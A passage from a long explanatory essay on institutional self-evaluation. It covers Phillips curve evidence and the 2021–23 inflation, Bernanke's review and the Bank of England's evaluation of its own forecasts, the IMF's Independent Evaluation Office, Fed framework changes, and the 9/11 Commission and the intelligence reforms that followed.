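The state constant removes lasting differences between states. The quarter constant removes whatever affects all states equally at a given time, including national supply shocks and beliefs about the Fed's long-run intentions. Local supply shocks could still interfere, so the researchers also used only the part of each state's unemployment that they could trace to nationwide changes in the industries located there. For example, an oil boom brings more customers to Texas restaurants without changing how the restaurants work.

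With that refinement, ψ is 0.34, so one extra percentage point of unemployment lowers yearly inflation by about a third of a point. The margin of error is wide, from roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The figure also includes the effect of future unemployment, since slumps last and firms expect them to. The researchers therefore calculated a second slope, κ, for the effect of a single quarter's unemployment with expected inflation held fixed, and found that it is only 0.0062.

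Without the quarter constants, κ falls from 0.0278 before 1990 to 0.0002 afterwards, as if the Phillips curve had almost disappeared. With them, it falls only from about 0.011 to 0.0055, and the difference is not statistically significant. The early estimate with the constants is imprecise, but even the top of its 95% range, about 0.023, is below the 0.0278 estimated without them. Most of the apparent flattening therefore seems to come from something that all states shared.

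Hazell and colleagues attribute most of the Volcker disinflation to a fall in expected inflation. Unemployment rose by about five percentage points between 1979 and 1982, and they estimate that this lowered inflation by only about two points. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, fell from 10% in 1981 to 4% in 1986. Forecasters' long-run inflation expectations fell by about four points over the same years, equal to two-thirds of the fall in core inflation.

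The state data don't directly test this last step. The quarter constants remove national expectations from the comparison, so the two-thirds figure comes from surveys of forecasters combined with a model in which inflation moves one for one with long-run expectations. The unemployment may still have been necessary even if the curve is flat. The researchers suggest that Volcker's willingness to tolerate it, and the fact that he kept his job, may have convinced people that he was serious, in which case unemployment lowered inflation mainly by changing what people expected.

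Differences between states may also not match the national effect. In earlier work, Nakamura and Steinsson found that when military spending in California rises by a dollar relative to Illinois, California's relative output rises by about $1.50. A national military build-up may raise output by much less per dollar, because the higher taxes and interest rates that come with it reduce output in both states and so cancel out of the comparison. Hazell and colleagues address this problem with a model in which the regional slope for locally sold goods equals the national one. The model assumes, among other simplifications, that workers never move between regions. They also checked the slope against national inflation, after adding a separate, steeper estimate for rents. It fits well after 1990, including the years after 2008, when many economists wondered why inflation had fallen so little. The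 fit is worst in the early 1980s, which they attribute to supply shocks.

### The inflation of 2021–23

By 2020 most specialists thought the Phillips curve was nearly flat. American inflation then reached about 6.4% in 2022, with unemployment no lower than just before the pandemic. In a talk, *It's Baaack* (Eggertsson and Benigno, 2024), Eggertsson admitted he had been wrong about inflation in 2021 and cited the estimate from US states as an example of the consensus behind the mistake.

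The 2023 paper *It's Baaack* argues that the Phillips curve bends. It measures the labour market by job vacancies per unemployed worker. Inflation hardly responds to changes in this ratio when it is below about one, but climbs steeply above that level because firms compete for scarce workers. The United States rarely had such shortages between 1978 and 2018, so a study of those years could be right about them and still mislead in 2021.

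The theory has passed some demanding tests. Hazell (2024), in *Discussion of It's Baaack*, notes that a slope estimated only on 1965–70, the previous period of severe shortage, fits 2021–24 well, including quarters after the first draft of *It's Baaack*. *It's Baaack* also argued that inflation could fall without a serious recession because firms would cut vacancies before jobs, which is roughly what happened. Gitti (2023) used data from metropolitan areas up to April 2023 and found that the slope was nearly three times as steep where labour markets were tighter than usual for the area.

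Hazell, who co-authored the original estimate, nevertheless defends a straight, flat curve. A flat curve fits the surge badly if expected inflation is measured from professional forecasters and markets, but well if it is measured from households. Firms, which set prices, raised their expectations even more than households did. Hazell also calculates that if the curve became ten times steeper, the government's pandemic stimulus could have raised inflation by about 22 percentage points, compared with 2.2 with the flat curve. Anyone who thinks the curve bends would have to assume that the stimulus raised output far less than Hazell allows.

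Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025), in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, tested for the bend in the Phillips curve across 19 American cities. The bend is obvious in the raw data but vanishes once they add a constant for each time period, as the study of states did, although tightness still differs considerably between cities. In national data, it also vanishes when they subtract the inflation that households or firms expected. It remains only when they use experts' forecasts, which were very inaccurate after 2020. They suspect that supply shocks raised expectations, which then raised prices further. Chodorow-Reich (2024), in *Discussion of The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks*, calculates that if each point of current inflation adds half a point to expected inflation, the feedback roughly doubles the original shock, even if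 the curve is completely flat.

This is strong evidence against inferring the bend directly from national figures. It doesn't explain why the slope from the 1960s worked so well. The mild disinflation fits both accounts, since expectations and supply shocks could also have subsided without a recession.

Work from 2026 complicates both positions. Liberty Street Economics' *Does the Phillips Curve Steepen When Costs Surge?* (2026) describes how large cost shocks can raise prices more than proportionately. *The awakening of inflation and the return of the Phillips curve* (2026) attributes much of the euro area's inflation surge to energy and supply-chain costs and reports that firms changed prices more often, so a labour shortage is evidently not the only cause of high inflation. Marcellus, an investment firm, quotes the economist Nicolas Petrosky-Nadeau's finding in its commentary *When the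 curve moves, it’s hard to stick the landing*: American inflation fell along the steep part of the curve after March 2022 much as expected, but the readings since January 2025 no longer lie on it.

Gitti warns that if a central bank assumes the Phillips curve is straight when it bends, it will let inflation rise sharply in the next labour shortage. Beaudry and colleagues fear that if the bank instead blames the bend for inflation that expectations caused, it will respond too weakly to the next supply shock that arrives without a labour shortage, and inflation will become entrenched. Vansteenberghe proposes designing decisions for the range of slopes consistent with the evidence.

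## How central banks and the IMF evaluate themselves

A central bank that publishes forecasts lets outsiders check its view of the economy. In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4% that winter and then fall gradually towards 2%. Inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, more than eight percentage points above the Bank's forecast for that time. In July 2023 the Bank's directors announced that Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Fed, would review how the Bank made and used its forecasts.

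### Bernanke's review

For *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) spent three weeks at the Bank, sat in on the meetings that led to an interest rate decision, and compared the Bank's record with those of six other central banks. He concluded that unusually large forecasting errors were probably inevitable. Other central banks and British forecasters had become less accurate to a similar degree, which suggests that the pandemic and the surge in energy prices mainly caused the errors.

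The comparison can't rule out a mistake that all the central banks made. They hire similar economists and use similar models, so if they shared a false belief, each would look normal next to the others. Bernanke acknowledged this possibility, writing that any faults of method were shared by central banks in general.

He was harsher about the Bank's tools. Some important software was out of date, and years of makeshift fixes had made the forecasting system unwieldy. Staff were so busy producing the next forecast that they had little time to learn from the last one. They usually started from the previous forecast and adjusted it slightly, which could hide a lasting change in the economy. He made twelve recommendations:

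1. Finish modernising the software that handles data.
2. Give dedicated staff the time and resources to maintain and develop models.
3. Replace or thoroughly overhaul COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model.
4. Make sure the new framework deals properly with the effects of interest rates, inflation expectations, wages, supply, and sectors such as energy and housing.
5. Have staff point out large forecast errors and trace their causes.
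6. Reward staff for building expertise in one area, and give those with advanced degrees leading roles in developing models.
7. Give the Monetary Policy Committee, the nine people who set interest rates, alternative scenarios as well as a central forecast.
8. Publish some of those scenarios.
9. Play down the central forecast, and warn readers when the committee doubts its assumptions.
10. Shorten the committee's policy summary and put fewer numbers in it.
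11. Drop the fan charts, which show the range of likely outcomes as widening bands.
12. Repair the tools first, and change policymaking and communication cautiously.

The ninth recommendation concerns the Bank's odd practice of assuming in its forecast that interest rates will follow the path financial markets expect, even if the committee expects something else. Bernanke discussed having the committee publish its own expected path instead, but left that decision for later.

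### Testing the forecasts

The Bank of England responded to the fifth recommendation in January 2026. Its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) tested ten years of forecasts for inflation, output growth, wage growth and unemployment.

They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. This measure gives large misses more weight, so errors of 1 and 7 points give a result of 5, although their plain average is 4. For forecasts of inflation one year ahead, the root mean squared error was 0.6 points in 2015–19 and 3.7 points in 2022–25.

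Forecast errors can grow because forecasters get worse or because the economy gets harder to predict. To separate the two, staff compared the Bank's forecasts with four alternatives that faced the same shocks. One was an autoregressive model, which predicts a variable only from its own recent values. The others were a larger statistical model, COMPASS without human judgement, and the average of outside forecasters. One year ahead, the autoregressive model's typical inflation error was 1.2 times the Bank's, and the outside forecasters' was 1.1 times. Two and three years ahead, there was little difference in accuracy between the Bank and any of the alternatives.

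The Bank did worse on unemployment. The autoregressive model's typical error was 0.3 times the Bank's for the current quarter and 0.8 times at one year ahead. Staff blame this partly on the government's repeated changes to the end date of its pandemic job-support scheme, but they admit that errors were also fairly large at other times. They claim in their summary that none of the rival forecasts would have outperformed the Bank's over the decade, which overstates the Bank's record on unemployment.

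To make the comparison fair, staff gave each model only the data available when the Bank made its own forecast. COMPASS still had an advantage because staff ran the 2025 version, whose designers had improved its treatment of energy after seeing what happened in 2022.

Staff then scored most forecasts against official figures as they stood three years later, because statisticians revise their first estimates of output and wages. Since August 2021, the typical error in the Bank's forecasts of current-quarter output growth has been 0.5 points against the first published figures and 1.4 points against the later ones. The Bank predicted the first estimates fairly well, but those estimates were wrong. American officials had a similar problem with their figures in the 1970s.

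The test for bias averages the forecast errors with their signs, so misses in opposite directions cancel out. Over the decade, inflation turned out 1.6 points higher on average than the Bank had forecast two years earlier. Nearly all of this came after the pandemic. The average error was 0.1 points in 2015–19 and 3.9 points in 2022–25. The autoregressive model's forecasts were also 3.9 points too low in 2022–25, so the bias may reflect a run of bad shocks rather than a fault specific to the Bank. The Bank's unemployment forecasts are harder to excuse, because they were too high on average throughout the decade and its own evaluators had noticed the same pattern in 2015.

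Finally, a forecast is efficient if nobody could have improved it using information available when it was made. Suppose that whenever staff raise their wage forecast by one point, wages end up half a point above the new forecast. Staff are then reacting too slowly and could do better by making bigger revisions. The inflation forecasts passed most tests of this kind, while those for output, wages and unemployment each failed several.

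### Where the eight points came from

To explain the miss, staff reran the August 2021 forecast as if the Bank had known future energy prices. Wholesale gas prices rose by more than 600% over 2021 and 2022. Energy prices accounted for about 4 of the 8.2 percentage points by which the forecast was too low in the last quarter of 2022. Staff used the 2025 model, so the result shows what the Bank might have forecast if it had known future energy prices and also understood their effects better.

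Under the Bank's usual assumptions, increases in other countries' export prices explain almost another point. Staff attribute two more points to those increases feeding into British prices unusually quickly and strongly. They estimated this by looking back at the inflation figures, so it is weaker evidence than the energy calculation.

The Bank's own actions also affected how far its forecast missed. In August 2021 markets expected interest rates to rise by 0.45 percentage points, but the committee raised them by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023. The larger increase presumably held inflation down, as with Friedman's thermostat, so the forecast would have missed by more if the committee had raised rates only as much as markets expected.

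Inflation then stayed high for longer than the Bank expected. Since mid-2021, inflation has averaged nearly two percentage points more than the Bank forecast two years ahead, and wage growth nearly three points more. Energy can't explain this, because wholesale energy prices fell faster than many of these forecasts assumed. Staff think workers won higher pay to make up for higher prices, and the higher pay then raised firms' costs. In a model that Bernanke developed with the economist Olivier Blanchard, adapted for Britain, this feedback added almost one point to inflation in late 2023. Staff also think firms and workers may have permanently changed how they set prices and wages, but they had only five completed three-year forecasts from this period to study, too few to settle the matter.

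### What the critics wanted

The Oxford economists David Hendry and John Muellbauer harshly criticised the Bank in *The Bernanke Review*, a collection of responses edited by Aikman and Barwell. By their account, someone had recently challenged the Bank to test its model on 1970s data, and the Bank replied that the decade was not relevant. Yet the 1970s had a war, an energy crisis and then high inflation, much like 2022.

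Hendry and Muellbauer also object that many forecasting models assume the economy returns to a fixed long-run average. Suppose a model expects inflation to move halfway back to 2% each year. When inflation is 6%, the model predicts 4% for the next year. If inflation stays at 6%, the forecast will be two points too low every year until someone changes the model. Adding the model's error from the previous year to its new forecast would fix this from the second year onwards. Hendry and Muellbauer report that a smoothed correction of this kind would have cut the typical error in official British productivity forecasts by 75% in the decade after 2010.

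Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, apply similar reasoning to inflation. They accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the failure but argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. They show that a forecaster could have used the Bank's errors, which were large, growing and in the same direction, to estimate the new trend. A forecaster who does this can mistake a temporary jump for a lasting one and overshoot when inflation turns. None of the three models in the Bank's comparison corrects itself in this way, so outperforming them doesn't show that the Bank reacted quickly enough.

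The journalist Chris Giles complained that Bernanke's fifth recommendation let the Bank examine its errors in private. The Bank did more than Bernanke had asked and published the evaluation, the data and the code. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the methods so that outsiders can check them.

DeAnne Julius, a founding member of the committee, wanted staff to be responsible for the forecast. She argued that negotiating a joint forecast every quarter takes up members' time and encourages groupthink. The Bank has partly made this change. The forecast was once the committee's "best collective judgement" and is now a staff proposal that a majority of members accept as a reasonable baseline. Another contributor, Shamik Dhar, suggested that separate groups of staff each build a rival scenario and present it to the committee early. He called them red teams,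 a term usually used for groups that attack an organisation's plans to find weaknesses.

Aikman and Barwell quote an anonymous economist who doubted that any of this would have helped in 2021. The economist thought policymakers had misjudged the economy and would have acted on those judgements however the Bank had presented its forecasts.

The most convincing changes are therefore the ones to the Bank's beliefs about the economy. Staff rewrote the treatment of energy in COMPASS, built a new model of world export prices, and shortened the delay they assume between a change in interest rates and its effects. The shorter delay is in the set of models the committee uses to compare policies, so it could affect a vote, though nobody can yet show that it has.

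### A test of one belief at a time

The Bank also borrowed a test from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble and advises its member countries. Blanchard, then the IMF's chief economist, and his colleague Daniel Leigh published *Growth Forecast Errors and Fiscal Multipliers* in 2013. A fiscal multiplier is how much output falls when a government cuts spending or raises taxes by one unit. Many European governments cut spending and raised taxes after 2009, and their economies did worse than forecasters had expected.

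Blanchard and Leigh compared countries using a simple equation:

growth error = α + β × planned budget tightening

The growth error is actual growth minus forecast growth, and planned tightening is a percentage of national output. If forecasters used the right multiplier, their forecasts already accounted for the planned tightening, and β should be about zero. Using forecasts from early 2010 for 26 European countries, Blanchard and Leigh found a β of about −1.1. On average, then, the growth error over two years was about 3.3 points lower for a country that planned to tighten by 3% of output than for one that planned no tightening. If forecasters had assumed a multiplier of 0.5, the true one was about 1.6.

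The countries that cut most also tended to have the worst debt and banking problems, which could have hurt growth anyway. Blanchard and Leigh adjusted for several of these problems, and the result largely held. It was weaker in forecasts for later years. Either forecasters had learned or the multiplier had fallen, but the equation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The paper made many economists doubt the low multipliers they had been using. Its effect on budgets is less clear, and Blanchard and Leigh warned that a high multiplier did not by itself make the cuts a mistake.

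Applied to the Bank of England's forecasts for 2011–2024, the method suggests that staff underestimated how strongly wages affect prices, how strongly low unemployment raises inflation, and how much and how quickly raising interest rates lowers inflation. The Bank treats these results as leads for further work, because they change with the years chosen and because a third factor may drive both variables in a relationship. Still, unlike an overall accuracy score, the method can identify the particular belief that staff need to change.

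### The IMF's internal watchdog

As chief economist, Blanchard was well placed to publish an embarrassing result. The IMF set up its Independent Evaluation Office in 2001 so that criticism would not depend on someone in his position choosing to make it. The office answers to the Executive Board, which represents member countries, not to the managing director. Its director serves a single six-year term and can't take a staff job at the IMF afterwards, and so has little to gain by pleasing management. When the board endorses a recommendation, management must produce a plan for carrying it out, and the board later receives reports on progress.

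In 2011 the office published a study of why the IMF had given so little warning of the financial crisis that began in 2007. In the spring of 2007 the IMF was still optimistic about the world economy, and it had praised American financial practices that later proved dangerous. The evaluators blamed groupthink, departments' failure to share what they knew, and a general belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. They also found that staff had little incentive to voice contrary views.

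Any such study risks hindsight bias, but the evaluators could point to a warning made in advance. In 2005, Raghuram Rajan argued that financial innovation was making the financial system riskier. Although he was the IMF's chief economist at the time, his argument had little influence on the IMF's regular reports.

The IMF did make regular checks of the financial sector compulsory for countries with the most important financial systems. But the board decided this in September 2010, months before the evaluation came out, so the crisis probably did more than the evaluation to prompt the change. The follow-up system can show whether management did what it promised, but not whether the IMF would now see a crisis coming.

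### The Fed changes its mind twice

The Fed's review of 2019–20 followed a decade in which inflation had mostly stayed below the Fed's 2% target. Officials worried that people would come to expect low inflation, leaving the Fed little room to cut interest rates in a recession. In August 2020 they announced that inflation should average 2% over time, so after a long spell below 2% they would aim for moderately higher inflation than that for a while. They also said they would respond to shortfalls of employment from its maximum level rather than to deviations in either direction, so low unemployment alone would no longer be a reason to raise rates.

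Within a year, inflation was well above 2%. In August 2025 the Fed dropped both the overshoot and the wording about shortfalls. Jerome Powell, then its chairman, said the idea of a deliberate, moderate overshoot had proved irrelevant because the inflation that arrived was neither deliberate nor moderate.

The economist Scott Sumner thinks this misdiagnoses the failure. A true average target requires a central bank to make up for inflation that was too high as well as too low. If inflation is 1% in one year and 5% in the next, averaging 2% over five years requires about 1.3% in each of the remaining three. The Fed promised to make up only for inflation that was too low. Sumner thinks a two-sided target would have pushed it to tighten sooner, so he takes the lesson of 2021 to be that the Fed did not really target an average. This is the usual defence of a failed policy that Levitt and March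 described, but it has some merit here because the written framework was one-sided.

Other central banks provide a rough check on how much the 2020 framework delayed the Fed's rate rises. The Bank of England, which had an ordinary 2% target, began raising rates in December 2021, only three months before the Fed. The European Central Bank, which had not adopted the Fed's framework, waited until July 2022. Inflation exceeded 10% in both the UK and the euro area, though energy prices hit Europe harder than the US. The framework may have delayed the Fed somewhat, but it can't have been the main reason central banks were late. The 2025 revision looks mostly like a change of wording, because the goal of overshooting 2% had stopped guiding policy well before officials deleted it.

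Kevin Warsh, who became chairman in 2026, has changed what the Fed does as well as what it writes. He objects to forward guidance, the practice of telling the public how the central bank expects to set interest rates. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reported that he did not submit an interest rate projection for the set the Fed published in June.

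He set out his reasons in an August speech, *In Our Time* (Warsh, 2026). He argued that officials who have half-promised a path for interest rates find it harder to change course. Markets that rely on the Fed's guidance also stop giving it independent information, so each side ends up hearing its own views repeated by the other. He cites a 2026 retrospective in which Christina and David Romer argue that the experience of 2021 strengthens the case that forward guidance can slow a central bank's reactions. He also cites a study by the Fed economist Eric Engstrom, who found evidence that survey and market forecasts move away from the Fed's earlier projections too slowly, which leads to predictable errors.

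Warsh reviewed the Bank of England's openness in 2014, and on his recommendation it cut its policy meetings from twelve a year to eight. At the Fed he has appointed five task forces, on inflation, communications, economic data, productivity and jobs, and the Fed's bond holdings (Reuters, *Fed's Warsh flags new tasks forces to study Fed operations*, 2026). The people named in Rugaber's *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026) include Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. Warsh hoped that most of the task forces would finish by the end of the year. The productivity and jobs group held a conference in November, but none of the five appears to have published recommendations by early December. Warsh changed the Fed's communications without waiting for their recommendations.

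### Forecasts that nobody can score

The Bank of England went further in April 2026, when war in Iran made energy prices very uncertain. Taylor, a member of the committee, points out in the speech *Central reservations* that the Bank's report that month contained three scenarios and no central forecast. In the mildest scenario, which Reuters (2026) summarised, oil and gas prices follow the path markets expect, households cut their spending, and inflation peaks at a little over 3.5%.

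Scenarios can help a committee prepare for more than one future, but they are hard to judge as right or wrong. If a bank publishes paths that lead to 3%, 4% and 6% inflation without saying how likely each is, then 5% inflation doesn't prove the bank wrong. David Aikman raised this objection in Aikman and Barwell's collection, noting that with fan charts people could at least check over a long period whether inflation had landed in each band as often as the Bank said it would.

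A bank can get around the problem by attaching probabilities to its scenarios, as Dhar does for an investment firm. Readers could then check whether outcomes that the bank rated at 20% happen about a fifth of the time. The bank could also rerun each scenario later with the actual energy prices, as staff did with the August 2021 forecast, provided it keeps the models and assumptions it used. The remaining error would show how well the bank understood the economy, apart from whether it guessed energy prices correctly.

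Some published forecasts give evaluators little to score. Benn Steil and Yuma Schuster found that Fed officials' longer-range inflation projections nearly always equal the 2% target. The Fed asks each official to assume that interest rates will follow the path the official thinks best, and almost anyone making that assumption will project that inflation returns to 2%. Officials are reporting what they intend, and the public would lose little if the Fed stopped publishing these projections. Forecasts for the next year or so are more informative because interest rates have had less time to bring inflation back to target.

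Warsh would rather have the public judge the Fed by whether it delivers stable prices and high employment. But those results depend on luck as well as policy, and a forecast made beforehand, with its assumptions written down, helps to separate the two. Bernanke adds that publishing forecasts forces policymakers to explain their past errors and what they are doing about them. Publishing projections also made Engstrom's study possible, since he needed years of them to show that people rely on them too much.

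Delayed publication might meet part of Warsh's objection. The Fed already waits about five years to release the confidential staff forecasts that the Romers used. A forecast released that late can't mislead markets, and researchers can still score it. But by then the officials who relied on it may have left, and the Fed may have kept making the same error.

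## The 9/11 Commission and the intelligence reforms

Large attacks are rare, so counterterrorism agencies get much less feedback than central banks, which can check their forecasts against new figures every month. The agencies depend heavily on post-mortems, which are inquiries into what happened in a failure and why. The best-known post-mortem followed 11 September 2001, when nineteen members of the Islamist group al-Qaeda hijacked four American airliners and killed 2,977 people. The 9/11 Commission published its findings in July 2004, and within five months Congress had reorganised American intelligence.

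### How the commission worked

President George W. Bush at first opposed an independent inquiry and preferred to leave the matter to Congress's intelligence committees. Victims' families campaigned for one, and in November 2002 Congress created the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States, usually called the 9/11 Commission. Bush's first choice as chairman, Henry Kissinger, resigned within weeks rather than name the clients of his consulting firm. Thomas Kean, a Republican former governor, replaced him, and Lee Hamilton, a Democratic former congressman, became vice-chairman. Each party filled five of the ten seats.

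The commission could subpoena documents and witnesses only if Kean and Hamilton agreed or six members voted for it, so neither party could issue a subpoena alone. It issued few subpoenas and mostly bargained for access. Staff went through more than 2.5 million pages of documents and interviewed more than 1,200 people. The White House let only a few people from the commission see the president's daily intelligence briefings, and Bush and Vice President Cheney answered questions together, in private and not under oath. The CIA refused to let the commission question captured planners of the attack. The commission's account of the plot therefore relies heavily on reports of interrogations, some involving torture, that the staff could not check.

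All ten members signed the final report. Kean and Hamilton had hired one staff for both parties, sought agreement on the facts before discussing recommendations, and avoided blaming individuals. Ernest May, a Harvard historian who helped write the report, later acknowledged that unanimity had drawbacks, because the writers avoided judgements about people that might have divided the members. Unanimity got the report taken seriously in an election year, but it did not guarantee that the report was correct.

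### Four kinds of failure

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, the chapter of the report that explains what went wrong, sorts the failures under imagination, policy, capabilities and management.

Several people had imagined something like the attack. Analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a suicide hijacking among their scenarios in 1999, but thought it unlikely because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners dropped an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, partly because it seemed too unrealistic. The commissioners used "imagination" to mean a more routine method, which intelligence agencies had developed since Pearl Harbor to avoid surprise: think through how an enemy might attack, work out what signs the preparations would give, look for those signs, and build defences against the worst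 possibilities. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never did this for aircraft used as weapons. The commissioners believed that if it had, analysts would soon have noticed that terrorists needed someone who was willing to die and could fly a large jet, which would have made flight training a sign worth watching. In August 2001 the FBI arrested Zacarias Moussaoui after he behaved suspiciously at a flight school in Minnesota. The CIA's director received a briefing headed "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but no warning followed.

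The policy failure was that two presidents treated al-Qaeda as a moderate problem. Before September 2001 it had killed fewer than 50 Americans, and officials considered an invasion of Afghanistan, where it was based, practically inconceivable. The commissioners also described a failure of capabilities, with agencies still equipped for the end of the Cold War. Air defence planners assumed that any hijacked plane would come from overseas, and the FBI could not connect what its agents knew in different cities. The FBI's acting director did not hear of Moussaoui's arrest until the day of the attacks.

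As for management, nobody could direct the agencies as a group. In December 1998 George Tenet, who ran the CIA and nominally oversaw the other intelligence agencies, wrote in a memo that "we are at war" with al-Qaeda and that he wanted no resources spared. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, thought the memo applied only to the CIA, while CIA officials thought it was meant for the other agencies.

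### Two men the CIA lost

The commissioners illustrated the management failure with the case of Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi, two of the five men who hijacked the plane that hit the Pentagon. In late 1999 the NSA intercepted communications about men called Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. The NSA's own database held enough information to work out Nawaf's full name, but it waited for another agency to ask, and none did.

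In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur and learned that he had a visa for the United States. It neither put him on a watchlist nor told the FBI. He and Hazmi flew on to Bangkok, where the CIA's alert arrived too late for anyone to follow them. The head of the agency's al-Qaeda unit twice told his superiors that the men were still being tracked, but the commission found no evidence that anyone tracked them after Bangkok. On 15 January both men landed in Los Angeles. In March the CIA's Bangkok station reported Hazmi's full name and his flight, but nobody at the agency recognized the significance of the report.

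A year later a source told the CIA that a leader of the October 2000 bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, had been at the Kuala Lumpur meeting. The CIA did not pass this to the FBI agents investigating the bombing, even when officials from both agencies met in June 2001. The CIA did not ask for the two men to be put on a watchlist until late August. The FBI then gave the search low priority, and a misunderstanding of the rules on sharing intelligence kept its criminal investigators out of it.

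The commissioners were cautious about whether different decisions would have stopped the attacks. They doubted that watchlisting the two men in 2000 would have been enough by itself, because neither was a pilot and al-Qaeda found substitutes when some of its operatives couldn't enter the country. If the FBI had let the men in and followed them, it might have learned more, since Hazmi later lived with one of the pilots, but it might also have lost them. The commissioners also argued that arresting the pair in August 2001 could have derailed the plot, although the FBI would have needed luck to find them in under three weeks.

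Kean has since gone much further. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) quotes him as saying that most Commission members felt the attack would have been prevented if the agencies had been talking to each other. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that one person responsible for the case would probably have kept pursuing it. It doesn't show whether that person should have been a manager in the Counterterrorist Center or the head of a new office above all the agencies.

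### From recommendations to law

Tenet's post combined three jobs: running the CIA, managing the intelligence agencies as a group and advising the president. The commission proposed giving the last two to a new national intelligence director. It also proposed a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) to pool intelligence on terrorism and plan operations across agencies.

The commission published its report in the middle of a presidential campaign. John Kerry, Bush's opponent, quickly endorsed all the recommendations, and Bush endorsed a weaker version of the proposed intelligence director a few days later. Bush created the NCTC by executive order in August 2004. The Senate passed its bill by 96 votes to 2, but Duncan Hunter, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, held up a compromise because he feared the Pentagon would lose control of the agencies that support troops in battle.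 Bush signed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act that December. The act also set standards for how analysts reason, mainly in response to the intelligence failure over Iraqi weapons.

The bargaining left the new Director of National Intelligence (DNI) with limited power over other agencies' budgets and staff, and the Act protected the existing authority of the departments that most of those agencies belong to. The NCTC could assign roles to other agencies but, as the House Intelligence Committee notes, could not direct the execution of operations. Congress rejected the proposals that would have reduced its own committees' power. The reforms therefore created the structure the commission had proposed without much of the authority it was supposed to need to work.

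### The critics and the commission's defence

Richard Posner, a federal judge, argued in the *New York Times* a month after publication that the commission's recommendations didn't follow from its account of the attacks. He thought the account mostly showed how hard it is to prevent an attack unlike any before it. He expected centralisation to reduce useful competition between agencies. He also thought investigators should not propose remedies, because the remedies they favour affect how they describe the problem.

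The 9/11 Commission recorded much evidence for Posner's view. Richard Clarke, the White House official who had pressed hardest for action against al-Qaeda, admitted that his advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the new administration had acted on it at once. He also said that a warning about suicide hijackers would have been one among tens or even hundreds of thousands. In December 1999, after arrests in Jordan and at the Canadian border, the FBI and other agencies shared information freely for several weeks, and some of it reached local police and airport managers. The commission took this as proof of what sharing could do. But the agencies did it under the old structure, which suggests that alarm mattered at least as much as organisation.

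Paul Pillar, a senior official at the Counterterrorist Center until 1999, criticized the commission's historical account in a 2006 article. The commissioners had emphasized that no national intelligence estimate on terrorism was produced between 1997 and the attacks. An estimate is a formal assessment on behalf of all the agencies, and the one from 1997 mentioned Osama bin Laden in only three sentences. Pillar objected that analysts did most of their strategic work in other forms, which the commission undervalued in order to make its case for reform. The commission's report supports him to some extent, since it lists nine briefings for top officials on bin Laden and related threats. But Pillar was also defending his own record, because the commissioners had quoted a passage he wrote months before the attacks that warned against redefining counterterrorism as a matter of catastrophic attacks.

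Amy Zegart, a political scientist, counted 340 recommendations for reforming the intelligence agencies in a dozen reports from the decade before the attacks. In her book *Spying Blind* (2007), she found that only 35 had been fully carried out and 268 had led to no action. Her count is a partial answer to Posner, because recommendations made before the attacks can't be products of hindsight. It doesn't show that they would have worked, though, because few had been tried. Zegart blamed organisations that could not adapt rather than careless individuals, and she thought the CIA and FBI were still adapting badly years later.

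The commissioners had a better defence against the charge of hindsight than Posner allowed. They opened their analysis by warning about hindsight, quoting the historian Roberta Wohlstetter's remark that after a disaster the signal is "always crystal clear". They judged the agencies by a method the agencies had developed, and found that nobody had applied it to the most likely attacker. An official could have followed that method without knowing which of the many warnings was the real one. The commissioners could also argue that the case for a stronger director did not rest on one event, since Congress had tried to strengthen Tenet's post in 1996 and his memo showed how little had changed. This defence works well for their findings on imagination but less well for the particular reorganisation they recommended.

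### The new system's first public failure

On 25 December 2009 a Nigerian named Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to blow up an airliner as it approached Detroit. His bomb failed to go off properly, and passengers overpowered him. His father had warned the American embassy in Nigeria about him the month before.

The Senate Intelligence Committee's inquiry, published in May 2010, found fourteen points of failure. The State Department had not revoked Abdulmutallab's visa, nobody had put him on a list that would have kept him off the plane, and the CIA had not circulated some of its reports. The committee also concluded that the NCTC was not properly organised for its mission and that no agency saw itself as responsible for tracking all terrorist threats. The 9/11 Commission had reached almost the same conclusion about Mihdhar's case, and the NCTC was meant to fix this problem.

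Analysts' access to information had still improved. In 2000 the FBI lacked the facts because the CIA had not sent them. In 2009 analysts at both the CIA and the NCTC had access to the relevant information but did not search all their databases or connect what they had. Easier sharing may have made this work harder by giving each analyst more to read. A single near miss can't show how often the new system succeeds, since even a system that catches nine plots out of ten will look bad in an inquiry into the tenth. In 2012 the government widened the NCTC's access to federal data, partly in response to this case.

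### Grading the reforms

Former commissioners issued a report card in December 2005. Of their 41 recommendations, they gave one an A-minus, twelve a B, nine a C, twelve a D and five an F, and marked two incomplete. They were grading whether the government had followed their advice, so no grade could have shown that the advice was wrong. In 2011 Kean and Hamilton complained that the DNI was still not the driving force they had envisioned and that its authority over budgets and personnel remained ambiguous. The House Intelligence Committee made much the same diagnosis in its review fifteen years later and proposed giving the DNI more budget authority. This is the familiar defence that nobody pursued the policy vigorously enough. It may be right here, given how much Congress weakened the original plan, but it is very hard to test.

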